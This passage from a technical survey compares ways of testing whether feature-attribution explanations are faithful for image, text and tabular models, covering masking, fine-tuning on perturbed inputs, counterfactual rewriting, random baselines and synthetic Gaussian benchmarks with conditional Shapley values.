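Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, match training and test more closely by making the test much simpler. They divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and remove one patch at a time. The in-domain single-deletion score is

score = average over images of corr(Aₘ, s(x) − s(drop({m}))), taken over the 16 patches m (higher is better)

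where Aₘ is the sum of the attributions in patch m, s is the logit of the correct class and corr is the rank correlation. This is faithfulness correlation with patches as the features and ranks in place of values.

Before the test, the model is fine-tuned on the training set with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. The test then compares each photograph with 16 copies, each missing a different patch, so the unaltered photograph is used 16 times. Altered and unaltered images therefore occur in the same proportions in training and testing, as does each position of the missing patch. The mask is also independent of the class, so the mutual information between them is zero.

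Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours and raised its accuracy on ordinary images slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%. On images missing the single patch whose removal lowered accuracy most, accuracy rose from 41.94% to 53.97%. Removing that patch lowered accuracy by 34 points before fine-tuning and 23 points after, which suggests that about a third of the original drop occurred because blank patches were unlike the original training data.

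To check that the fine-tuned model still resembled the original, Hesse and colleagues compared the probabilities that each gave to the correct class. The average difference was 0.049, against 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older architecture. Similar probabilities don't prove that two models use the same features, but Grad-CAM maps were also much more alike between the original and fine-tuned models than between the two architectures.

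Fine-tuning changed which method ranked first. On the original ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.342 and the best version of Integrated Gradients scored 0.261. On the fine-tuned network, Grad-CAM fell to 0.236, while Integrated Gradients stayed almost the same at 0.255. The full rankings before and after fine-tuning still had a correlation of 0.89. Random and blurred fills gave nearly the same ranking as the zero fill (correlations of 0.99 and 0.96) when fine-tuning and testing used the same fill. These rankings are far more stable than the curves that Picard and colleagues examined, but removing one patch from an otherwise intact photograph is also a much milder change.

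Signed attributions did better than absolute ones here, scoring 0.196 against 0.111 for Integrated Gradients. In an ordinary deletion test on the same architecture, they did worse, scoring 0.162 against 0.264. Hesse and colleagues suspected that this was because so much of the image is gone by the end of a deletion run. When they recomputed the attributions after each step, the signed versions did better in that test too. An attribution describes the model's response to a specific image, and its signs seem to become unreliable once most of that image is missing.

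Like comprehensiveness, the test can miss redundant evidence. If a dog's face and its tail are each enough for a confident "dog" classification, the test treats both as unimportant. BagNet-33, which classifies an image by combining evidence from small patches, scored 0.797, about three times the best result for ResNet-50. Its explanations may well be more faithful, but part of the difference may arise because the test removes one patch at a time, which suits a network that treats patches almost independently.

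Because the score depends only on the order of the patches, it can also be compared across models. Attribution methods generally scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 and lowest on a vision transformer, and they scored lower on deeper ResNets than on shallow ones. Attributions computed for logits nearly always scored higher than those computed for probabilities, as would be expected if weak positive contributors are common.

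### Training with perturbations from the start

In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) include perturbed images in the model's original training. In half of the training batches, they set random pixels to zero and turn a few of these into black squares of random size. On ImageNet and Food-101, the share of randomly chosen pixels varies between batches from 0% to 30%, and the squares are up to 10 pixels wide. The evaluator then runs an ordinary removal test on the trained model, setting the removed pixels to zero.

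The augmentation lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food-101 and from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10, but the removal curves began to behave as theory predicts. Removing the pixels with the most negative attributions initially raised the logit, as removing evidence against the class should. In the ordinary models, it lowered the logit from the start. Training with random rectangles alone, a common technique for making classifiers robust, did not have this effect.

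Brocki and Chung score a method by the gap between the curves for the two removal orders, much as SRG does. On Food-101, the augmentation changed the ranking completely:

| Attribution method | Ordinary training | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

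SmoothGrad-Squared ranked first with ordinary training, and nearly first in ROAR. With augmentation, the signed methods scored more than twice as high. Brocki and Chung attribute this to a more reliable test. But the attributions also come from the augmented network, which may be easier to explain, and the table doesn't separate these two effects.

They also point out that a gradient alone can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. In the model f = wx, the gradient is w whether x is positive or negative, and only the product wx has the right sign. Cai and colleagues ranked pixels by raw SmoothGrad values, without multiplying by the input. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the highest-ranked tenth of pixels reached 83.45% accuracy, and those trained on the lowest-ranked tenth reached 84.16%. We would expect this if the sign carried almost no information and only the size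 mattered.

The schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | What the evaluator trains | Cost | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | New models from scratch, on images without their top-ranked pixels | 25 trainings per attribution method and dataset in the original study | How much class information is left in the data, including in the shape of the masks |
| KEAR | New models from scratch, on the top-ranked pixels only | As for ROAR, at the same number of levels and repeats | How much class information the top-ranked pixels and their mask contain |
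| KAFT-C | The last layer of the original model, on the top-ranked pixels of a tenth of the training images | About a hundredth of KEAR | How much of that information the original hidden layers can still extract |
| F-Fidelity | One copy of the model, on randomly masked inputs | One fine-tuning, then about nine minutes per method on Tiny-ImageNet | How far the copy depends on the features marked by explanations of the original |
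| In-domain single deletion | One copy of the model, with one random patch missing from half of the images | About seven hours for ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Whether attributions for the copy predict the effect of removing one patch from it |
| Perturbation augmentation | The model itself, with random pixels and squares missing | One ordinary training and 0.3 to 2 points of accuracy | How well attributions for the augmented model rank the pixels it uses |

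## Running the tests on text and language models

Text has no equivalent of the grey patch used to cover part of an image. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and almost any replacement token carries some meaning. Deleting a token avoids this problem but shifts the rest of the text forward and often breaks the grammar. It can also reverse the meaning, as when "not good" becomes "good".

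Some models have a mask token that stands for a hidden word. BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used models for classifying text, were trained on sentences with about 15% of the tokens hidden, but a removal test may hide all of them. Generative models, which write one token at a time, usually have no mask token, so a mask is an unfamiliar symbol in their input.

Generative models also differ from classifiers in their output, which is a sequence rather than one probability per class. The test in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) keeps the original answer fixed, replaces sentences of the prompt with the end-of-text token, and tracks the answer's probability. This replacement isn't neutral either, since a model may have learned that whatever follows the token belongs to a new text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs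 via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead has the model write a new answer and measures how far that answer still implies or resembles the original sentence. The paper notes that models can write plausible text from memory, which limits comprehensiveness for every method.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) list further problems with large language models in *From Plausible to Actionable*. A model may keep predicting a sentiment after the evaluator has removed every word that expresses one. It may refuse to answer when the text looks unnatural, change its answer because a comma is missing, or give different answers to the same prompt across runs. They argue that an unchanged prediction can itself be evidence against an explanation that names particular words. That seems right for a single explanation, but if a model answers from memory, all explanations will score close to zero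 and the test can't rank them.

### One sentence, four replacements

Suppose a model classifies "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive, and an explanation ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest. The evaluator removes these two words to measure comprehensiveness and keeps only these two to measure sufficiency. In the table, □ stands for the mask token.

| Replacement | Two words removed | Only the two words kept |
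|---|---|---|
| Deletion | a witty movie | gorgeous seductive |
| Masking | a □ witty □ movie | □ gorgeous □ seductive □ |
| Random words from other texts | a from witty table movie | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Rewriting by a second model | a tedious witty lifeless movie | the gorgeous but seductive trap |

Deletion happens to leave a normal phrase in the first column but not in the second. Masking preserves the positions of the words, which helps only if the model was trained with the mask token. Rewriting gives the most fluent text, but it introduces "tedious" and "lifeless", which are new evidence for a negative review.

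The phrase comes from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), which works through the case where only the two words remain. The probability of "positive" is 0.78 for the full phrase and 0.50 for an empty text. When the other words are deleted, the probability is 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. When random words replace them instead, the same model and explanation give a probability of 0.61, and the two words preserve only 39%.

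### Training the model on masked text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) gave an early and detailed account of the problem for text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that when an evaluator replaces some words and the output of a single trained model changes, the replacement is clearly the cause, so they reject the usual argument that distribution shift hides the cause of a drop. They object instead that the size of the change depends on things that people don't expect an explanation to describe.

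One example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Removing the word leaves a lone mask token, so every test compares the model's output for the word with its output for that token. Training never included a lone mask, so this reference value depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings. The three small models that agreed on all real data had the same problem.

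Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words, using ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 and SNLI. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other. The researchers removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. It was highest when they replaced the words with mask tokens or stopped the model from attending to them. Replacing the words' vectors with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than masking for BERT on SST-2.

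The most natural replacement method averaged the model's predictions over likely words that another model generated for the gaps. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign that the inputs are out of distribution. But a fluent replacement can also lower accuracy by adding evidence for a different label, so this comparison may be unfair to the method.

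Their remedy is to train on masked inputs. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the ways of removing words almost disappeared.

The explanation scores also changed. On SNLI, the Anchors method had better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary models (11.93 against 20.00, in percentage points, where lower is better) but worse sufficiency on the retrained ones (30.96 against 27.08). On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, comprehensiveness fell from 55.78 to 31.62 for explanations chosen as the best of many random sets of words. Hase and colleagues explain that out-of-distribution inputs make it easier to find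 words whose removal moves the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

The score may also fall because the new model depends less on any particular word than the original did. A model that has often seen "a □ witty □ movie" with the label "positive" has learned to predict that label from "witty" alone. If this is the reason, the lower score is correct for the new model but doesn't show that the original model's score was wrong.

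Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, propose avoiding this mismatch by deploying the masked-trained model itself. They fine-tune RoBERTa with half of each batch intact and the other half masked at a random rate between 0% and 100%. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text, although training took roughly twice as many passes and sometimes failed on two synthetic datasets. When every word was masked, the masked-trained models did about as well as always guessing the most common class, while the ordinary models did worse.

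Madsen and colleagues also check the inputs with a statistical test. It records the typical range of the model's internal values on randomly masked validation texts, then measures how unusual those values are on texts masked according to an explanation. Only the models trained with masking passed consistently. They note that passing doesn't prove the inputs are in distribution, because it only means the test didn't find a difference.

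To score an explanation, they mask the top-ranked tokens in steps, recompute the attributions after each step, and compare the loss of performance with the loss from random masking. A score of 0 means the loss is the same as with random masking, and 100 means performance falls immediately to its level on fully masked text. The scores for SST-2 were as follows.

| Attribution method | Score |
|---|---|
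| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 |
| Plain gradient | 40.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 45.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 105.6 |
| Leave-one-out (mask one word at a time), signed | 171.3 |
| Beam search | 187.3 |

Signed methods can exceed 100 because they mask only the evidence for one class, which pushes the model towards the other. Leave-one-out uses the same masks as the test, and beam search looks for the removal order with the best test score, so both have a built-in advantage.

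This approach suits someone who can still choose which model to deploy, but the scores may not apply to a model already in use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and makes training on the perturbed inputs part of the definition of faithfulness, which makes a removal test on an ordinary model invalid by that definition. Generative models lack a mask token, so they need an additional step. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding a mask token during training, or telling the model in the prompt that some content has been redacted.

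### Masking part of each word

A model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, set some of these numbers to zero instead of removing whole words. If a word's importance is a, on a scale from 0 to 1, then each number in its vector survives with probability

- a, for soft sufficiency
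- 1 − a, for soft comprehensiveness

If a word has importance 0.9 and is represented by a vector of ten numbers, soft sufficiency keeps nine of the numbers on average, and soft comprehensiveness keeps one. The evaluator then measures the change in the output, as in the ordinary metrics, and divides it by the change from setting the whole input to zero. Every word contributes according to its importance, so the evaluator does not have to choose how many words count as the explanation.

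Zhao and Aletras tested the metrics by pairing real explanations with random ones and counting how often each metric gave the real one a better score. They used five attribution methods on four datasets, with BERT and two similar models. The real explanation scored better in 52.9% of pairs with soft comprehensiveness and 39.4% with the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% with the soft version and 34.9% with the ordinary one.

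These are improvements, but chance would give 50%. Some of the failures may be ties, since the formulas set negative drops to zero and a tie counts as a failure. The results also varied by task. Soft comprehensiveness ranged from 40.6% on a reading-comprehension dataset to 64.9% on news topics. The method resembles dropout, a training technique that sets random values to zero, but a word with nine-tenths of its vector zeroed is still an unusual input.

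### Keeping the same amount of text

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) demonstrates another bias of soft metrics on generative models. The soft sufficiency test keeps more of the text for attribution methods that give higher scores on average. The table shows the size of this effect for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on IMDb film reviews. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own attribution method, which combines gradients with attention.

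| Attribution method | Words kept on average | Uncontrolled soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second of all the methods tested, apparently because they kept the most words.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

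average of aᵢ^α over all words = π

Suppose four words have scores of 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, with an average of 0.30. For a target average of 0.50, the exponent α is 0.5, and the scores become 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The order stays the same, but the test now keeps half of the words on average, as it does for every other method. The procedure repeats this for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws for each, and takes the area under the resulting curve.

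The output score is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities, over the whole vocabulary, before and after the change. For longer answers, they measure this distance at every fifth token and average the results. Unlike Zhao and Aletras, they keep or blank each word's whole vector, which again removes some words completely, as the soft metrics were meant to avoid doing.

Nine ways of scoring words were tested on Llama and on Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, with three classification datasets and two generation datasets. No method clearly led on controlled sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead isn't very convincing. On Llama it scored 0.919, while DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with a reference value, scored 0.887. Its lead there comes entirely from BoolQ, where scores were several times higher than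 on most other datasets. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM scored 0.55 and came fourth, behind Value Zeroing and attention at 0.57 and narrowly behind DeepLIFT. On Mistral, random scores had the best comprehensiveness on SST-2.

Huang and Chan also ran a version of the test that freezes the model's attention weights at their values for the original text, so the perturbed words can't change which other words the model attends to. With the weights frozen, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh in average comprehensiveness on Llama. Controlling the amount of text removes one unfair advantage, but the ranking still depends on how the evaluator runs the perturbed text through the model.

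### Rewriting the important words

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) uses a second language model, the editor, to rewrite the text in a way meant to keep it natural.

1. Train the editor on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked. Each example also gives the correct label and the original text, so the editor learns to fill gaps in a way that fits a label.
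2. Mask the 10% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest.
3. Give the editor the masked text and the label that the tested model considers second most likely, and have it fill the gaps.
4. If the tested model's prediction doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

An explanation scores well if the editor needs to change few words. The tested model was Gemma-2b, a small generative model from Google. One version was fine-tuned for each dataset, and the other was an off-the-shelf instruction-following model. The editors were two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion.

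To detect distribution shift, they flagged an altered text if it was less probable, according to the tested model, than 99% of the originals. The table shows the percentage of altered texts flagged on SST-2, averaged over the five levels of masking, for explanations based on gradient size and for those from KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP.

| Replacement | Gradient, fine-tuned | Gradient, off-the-shelf | KernelSHAP, fine-tuned | KernelSHAP, off-the-shelf |
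|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor, Pythia 1.4B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Editor, Pythia 2.8B | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Editor, GPT-J | 0.7 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 6.4 |
| Deletion | 0.3 | 19.9 | 0.6 | 81.4 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6 | 97.5 | 1.3 | 99.8 |
| Mask token | 0.0 | 94.8 | 0.0 | 98.5 |
| No attention to the word | 0.1 | 80.9 | 0.0 | 74.1 |

For the off-the-shelf model, the editors clearly produce the least unusual text. The shift can also depend heavily on the explanation. With deletion, the share flagged was four times as high for KernelSHAP as for the gradient.

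The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to damaged text, but they also cite evidence that it removes general knowledge of language needed to recognise such damage. Because the detector relies on the tested model's own probabilities, a fine-tuned model may have lost the ability to detect strange sentences. Hase and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuned models lost much more accuracy on masked text than their retrained ones, so fine-tuning on a task doesn't reliably solve the problem.

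The rankings of attribution methods followed the same pattern. All seven replacements gave similar rankings on the fine-tuned model, but only the three editors gave rankings similar to one another's on the off-the-shelf model. This similarity is encouraging but doesn't prove that the rankings are right, because all three editors were trained on the same task and could make the same mistakes.

With the smallest editor on SST-2, scoring the input by the gradient's size required masking an average of 33.5% of it for the fine-tuned model, compared with 44.6% for random scores. The editor changed the prediction for 67.5% of the texts with the gradient's size and 22.5% with random scores. On the off-the-shelf model, the masking percentages were closer, at 41.4% and 44.8%, and on news topics no method consistently beat random scores. Integrated Gradients did no better than random on the fine-tuned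 model for SST-2, but it used only five steps between the reference and the input, which may approximate the method poorly.

The main weakness is that an editor adds new evidence. If the neutral word "movie" is masked in "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", the editor can replace it with "failure". If this changes the prediction, an explanation that wrongly ranked "movie" first gets an excellent score. The test therefore measures where a new word could change the prediction, which isn't always where the original evidence was. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge the related risk that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the tested model.

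### Comparing explanations with random words

Basu and Chakraborty leave the tested model unchanged and accept that every replacement causes some distortion. Their framework, ICE, compares each explanation with random word sets of the same size, using more than one kind of replacement. F-Fidelity instead adapts a copy of the model to missing features.

The main experiments test seven generative models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on SST-2, IMDb, AG News (news topics) and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations. For each of 500 texts per dataset, the evaluator keeps the top-ranked 20% of tokens and either deletes the rest or replaces them with random words from other texts. The win rate is how often the explanation preserves more of the output than 50 random sets do. A rate above 55% counts as at least weak evidence of faithfulness.

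Changing the replacement moved the result across this threshold in 5 of the 28 comparisons for attention. The table shows these five, followed by a case where the two replacements agreed.

| Model and dataset | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, random words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDb | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
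| LFM2, AG News | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The 44-point gap in the first row is exceptional, since the median difference on short texts was 1.7 points in favour of deletion, but it reverses a comparison between methods. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, gradients had win rates of 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with random words, which put them slightly behind attention in one test and far ahead in the other. On the long IMDb reviews, most models had higher win rates with random words than with deletion. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four-fifths of a long review damages it too badly.

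With deletion, explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 cases, and 14 of those were for gradients. Half of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, which may be little more than noise, but others were clearly bad. For "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient on one Llama model ranked "a" first and did worse than every random set.

Raw scores can hide such failures. In a separate experiment with ten large models, Basu and Chakraborty removed sentences from the models' written reasoning. Raw scores and win rates led to different verdicts in 53 cases, and in 49 of these only the raw score was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 because removing almost anything changed the output, but the win rate was 19%.

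Comparing an explanation with random sets cancels only the damage common to both. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced words with an unknown-word token on GPT-2, the win rate for attention on SST-2 fell from 59.8% to 12.9%. The random sets used the same unfamiliar token, but it hurt the real explanations more. Basu and Chakraborty therefore use masking only for models such as BERT.

Random replacement can produce text such as "gorgeous a seductive an", which has familiar words and roughly the original length but is not grammatical English. This weakens the claim that it is an in-distribution alternative to deletion. The inserted words can also be evidence for a label. A filter blocks words that reveal the label, but an audit of 490 texts found that 3.7% still contained some. Win rates for those texts differed from the rest by 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

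The wording of the prompt affected the results as much as the replacement did. On SST-2, the win rate for attention on GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts that asked for the same classification. GPT-2's accuracy with these prompts ranged from 52% to 74%, and guessing would give about 50%, so some of the explanations were for predictions little better than guesses.

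## Using synthetic data whose distribution is known exactly

A realistic fill is a value that could have occurred together with the remaining features. For photographs and text, nobody knows the distribution that the data came from, so evaluators have to approximate such values with a second model. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, avoid the approximation by generating the data themselves, which lets them replace a removed feature with draws from its exact distribution given the remaining features. Their library, XAI-Bench, applies this method, called conditional removal, to tables of numbers.

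Conditional removal gives the output that the remaining features justify, which is the quantity r in the earlier split of the drop. The evaluator fills in the removed features in many ways that are plausible given the remaining ones, runs the model on each completed input and averages the outputs. Every completed input comes from the training distribution, so the drop reflects only lost information.

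### The Gaussian case

XAI-Bench draws its features from a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a mixture of Gaussians or a multinomial distribution (counts that add up to a fixed total). Each has a formula for the distribution of some features given the others. For the Gaussian, let the subscript 1 stand for the removed features and 2 for the remaining ones, with means μ and covariances Σ. Given the remaining values x₂, the removed features are again Gaussian, with

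mean = μ₁ + Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ (x₂ − μ₂)

covariance = Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ Σ₂₁

The paper's covariance formula has a plus sign where it should have a minus, and so does its version for mixtures. Learning the value of one feature can't make a Gaussian feature correlated with it more uncertain. For two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the correct formula reduces the variance of one given the other from 1 to 0.75, while the printed formula raises it to 1.25.

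For two standard features a and b with correlation ρ, a has mean ρb and variance 1 − ρ² given b. Suppose the model is f = 2a + b and the input is (1, 1), so the output is 3. With ρ = 0.5, removing a replaces it with draws that average 0.5, and the average output falls to 2. Removing b instead lowers the average output to 2.5.

| Removal | Change from removing a | Change from removing b |
|---|---|---|
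| Zero fill | 2 | 1 |
| Conditional, correlation 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conditional, correlation 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At a correlation of 0.99, neither feature seems to matter, although removing both would lower the average output from 3 to 0. Conditional removal measures only the part of a feature that the others don't predict, so it is a poor guide to which features the model uses.

At high correlation, a slightly different input can also reverse the order of the two changes. If a is 0.99 instead of 1, it equals the value that b predicts, so removing a changes nothing, while removing b still changes the output by 0.02. Such small differences are hard to measure by sampling. When a is removed, the output has a standard deviation of about 0.28 across draws, so estimating the change of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.002 takes about 20,000 draws.

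### Averaging outputs and averaging inputs

A faster procedure is to average the draws first and run the model once on that average. For a linear model this gives the same result, and Chen and colleagues rely on that to compute conditional SHAP values efficiently. For other models the two procedures can give different results. For f = a² at (1, 1) with correlation 0.5, the average of a² over the draws is 0.5² + 0.75 = 1, the same as the original output, so removing a has no effect on average. But the average of a is 0.5, and running the model on that gives 0.25, a drop of 0.75.

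The average may also be a value that never occurs. If a column contains only −1 and 1, equally often, every draw is a real value but the average is 0. Three of the five metrics in XAI-Bench average outputs. The other two use average inputs, which ROAR feeds in directly and infidelity adds noise to.

The library can also draw the removed values independently of the remaining ones, as interventional SHAP does, but this brings the distribution shift back. With a correlation of 0.99 and b = 1, nearly all real values of a lie between 0.57 and 1.41, while about 79% of independent draws fall outside that range. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), who present *shapr*, a software package for conditional Shapley values, object that the model's output for such combinations has little practical relevance. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025)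 calls creating such inputs a serious oversight, though it grants that methods like LIME aim instead to understand the model across the whole input space.

### Credit for features the model ignores

Keeping inputs plausible has a drawback when the evaluator uses conditional Shapley values as the reference. Suppose the model is f = a, so it ignores b, and the input is again (1, 1) with correlation 0.5. A Shapley value averages the effect of learning a feature over the sets of features that might already be known.

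- If nothing is known, learning that b = 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.5.
- If a is known, learning b changes nothing.

The average is 0.25, so b receives a quarter of the credit and a receives three quarters. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the general formula for two standard features, in which the unused feature receives ρ/2 times its own value times the other feature's weight.

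Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this is a mistake about causes. They distinguish a feature of the real object from the number entered into the model. A person's weight and body mass index move together, but anyone can enter a new weight and leave the other number unchanged. The entered numbers cause the output, so they conclude that removed values should be drawn independently. Rozenfeld reaches the same conclusion by another route. With two features, the conditional Shapley value is the average of the values under two causal assumptions, one that a causes b and the other that b causes a. In the example, b gets 0 under the first and 0.5 under the second, although the data establish neither. Independent draws create implausible inputs, which he regards as a practical problem that evaluators can at least partly remedy.

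Crediting an unused feature can still be useful. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may depend on a sensitive feature through correlated features even after a developer has excluded it, and that conditional Shapley values can reveal this. For debugging, where an explanation should be true to the model, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) favours the independent version.

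Removing a single feature conditionally doesn't create this problem. If the model ignores b, replacing b alone never changes the output. Two metrics can therefore use the same exact distribution and still disagree about the right answer. Suppose f = a + 0.3c, where a and b have a correlation of 0.9 and c is independent of both. At (1, 1, 1), the possible references are:

| Feature | Weight times value | Change from conditional removal of this feature alone | Conditional Shapley value |
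|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

c ranks first under conditional removal but last by Shapley value. The exact Shapley values would get a faithfulness correlation of −0.74 as an explanation, and weight times value would get only 0.11.

### How seven attribution methods scored

The main experiments use five Gaussian features with the same correlation between every pair. The labels come from a linear formula, a step function, a sum of curved functions, or two linear formulas that apply to different parts of the input space. Liu and colleagues trained linear regressions, decision trees and small neural networks on 1,000 examples and explained 100 test examples, repeating each experiment ten times.

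The comparison included seven attribution methods and a baseline of random weights. Three of the methods are versions of SHAP: the official software, a brute-force implementation, and SHAPR, which is designed to estimate conditional Shapley values from the data. The others are LIME; MAPLE, which fits a linear model to similar training examples; L2X, which searches for the features that carry the most information about the output; and breakDown, which picks features one at a time according to their effect.

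Of the five metrics, faithfulness correlation, infidelity and ROAR are adapted from the versions described earlier. Monotonicity restores features in order of attributed importance and checks whether their effects follow the same order. Shapley agreement is the correlation between the attributions and the trained model's conditional Shapley values, computed from the known distribution. Computing these values requires an average output for every set of features, which is 32 sets for five features and over a million for 20.

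The table gives the results for a neural network trained on the curved functions with a correlation of 0.5. Higher scores are better for every metric except infidelity.

| Attribution method | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | ROAR | Shapley agreement | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.380 | 0.004 | 0.114 |
| SHAP | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.455 | 0.810 | 0.050 |
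| SHAPR | 0.799 | 0.550 | 0.465 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| LIME | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.432 | 0.711 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.478 | 0.543 | 0.432 | 0.530 | 0.019 |
| L2X | 0.000 | 0.535 | 0.365 | −0.014 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | 0.110 | 0.562 | 0.329 | −0.127 | 0.126 |

The metrics disagree, and for most of them distribution shift can't be the reason. The clearest case is breakDown, which ranked last on Shapley agreement and first on monotonicity. Liu and colleagues suggest that monotonicity suits a method that greedily chooses the features with the largest effects.

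The monotonicity result is weak evidence, though. All the scores lie between 0.517 and 0.562, close to the 0.525 for random weights, and they varied by about 0.02 between trials. The definition is also inconsistent. In the text, the score counts steps where a higher-ranked feature has a larger effect than the next one, but in the printed formula it counts steps where the effect is smaller or equal, so high scores are bad if the software follows the formula.

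The metrics also disagree about L2X, which did no better than random weights on faithfulness correlation and Shapley agreement but came second on infidelity. Infidelity depends on the size of the attributions, and the adapted L2X produces small positive weights that add up to 1, whereas the random weights are much larger. Small attributions predict small changes, which may be enough for a low error. L2X was also at a general disadvantage because it had 1,000 training examples instead of the million used in its original tests. MAPLE may have come first on infidelity partly because the formula gives better scores to slopes, and MAPLE reports the slopes of a local linear model.

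SHAPR's lead on Shapley agreement is expected, because the reference values are the conditional Shapley values it is designed to estimate. The result confirms that SHAPR estimates these values well, but doesn't establish that they are the right explanation of the network.

When Liu and colleagues varied the correlation between features in the linear data, most methods had a faithfulness correlation above 0.9 with independent features, and the scores generally fell as the features became more correlated. LIME lost up to about 90% of its score at a correlation of 0.99. The example with f = 2a + b suggests that the metric contributes to this drop, because at 0.99 it compares attributions with tiny changes whose order can flip when an input moves by 0.01. Liu and colleagues present the drop as a failure of the attribution methods, which may be true of methods that assume independent features.

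### Imitating a real table

Liu and colleagues recommend that evaluators who already have a dataset build a synthetic copy of it. They illustrate this with a dataset of 4,898 wines, each described by 11 measurements and a quality rating.

1. Rescale each measurement to mean 0 and variance 1, and compute the covariances.
2. Draw new examples from a Gaussian distribution with those covariances.
3. Label each new example with a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up the ratings of the most similar real wines.

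Liu and colleagues measured the fit with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. The divergence averaged 0.20 over single features and was 0.23 for the ratings. A copy of a forest-fire table with 12 features was closer to the original, averaging 0.17 for the features and 0.15 for the burned area. They call both a good fit.

These figures compare one column at a time, so they don't test whether the copy preserves the relationships between columns. A Gaussian distribution reproduces the covariances but not, for example, a relationship that holds only above some threshold. It can also generate negative amounts of a substance. So conditional removal is exact for the copy but may still produce implausible wines.

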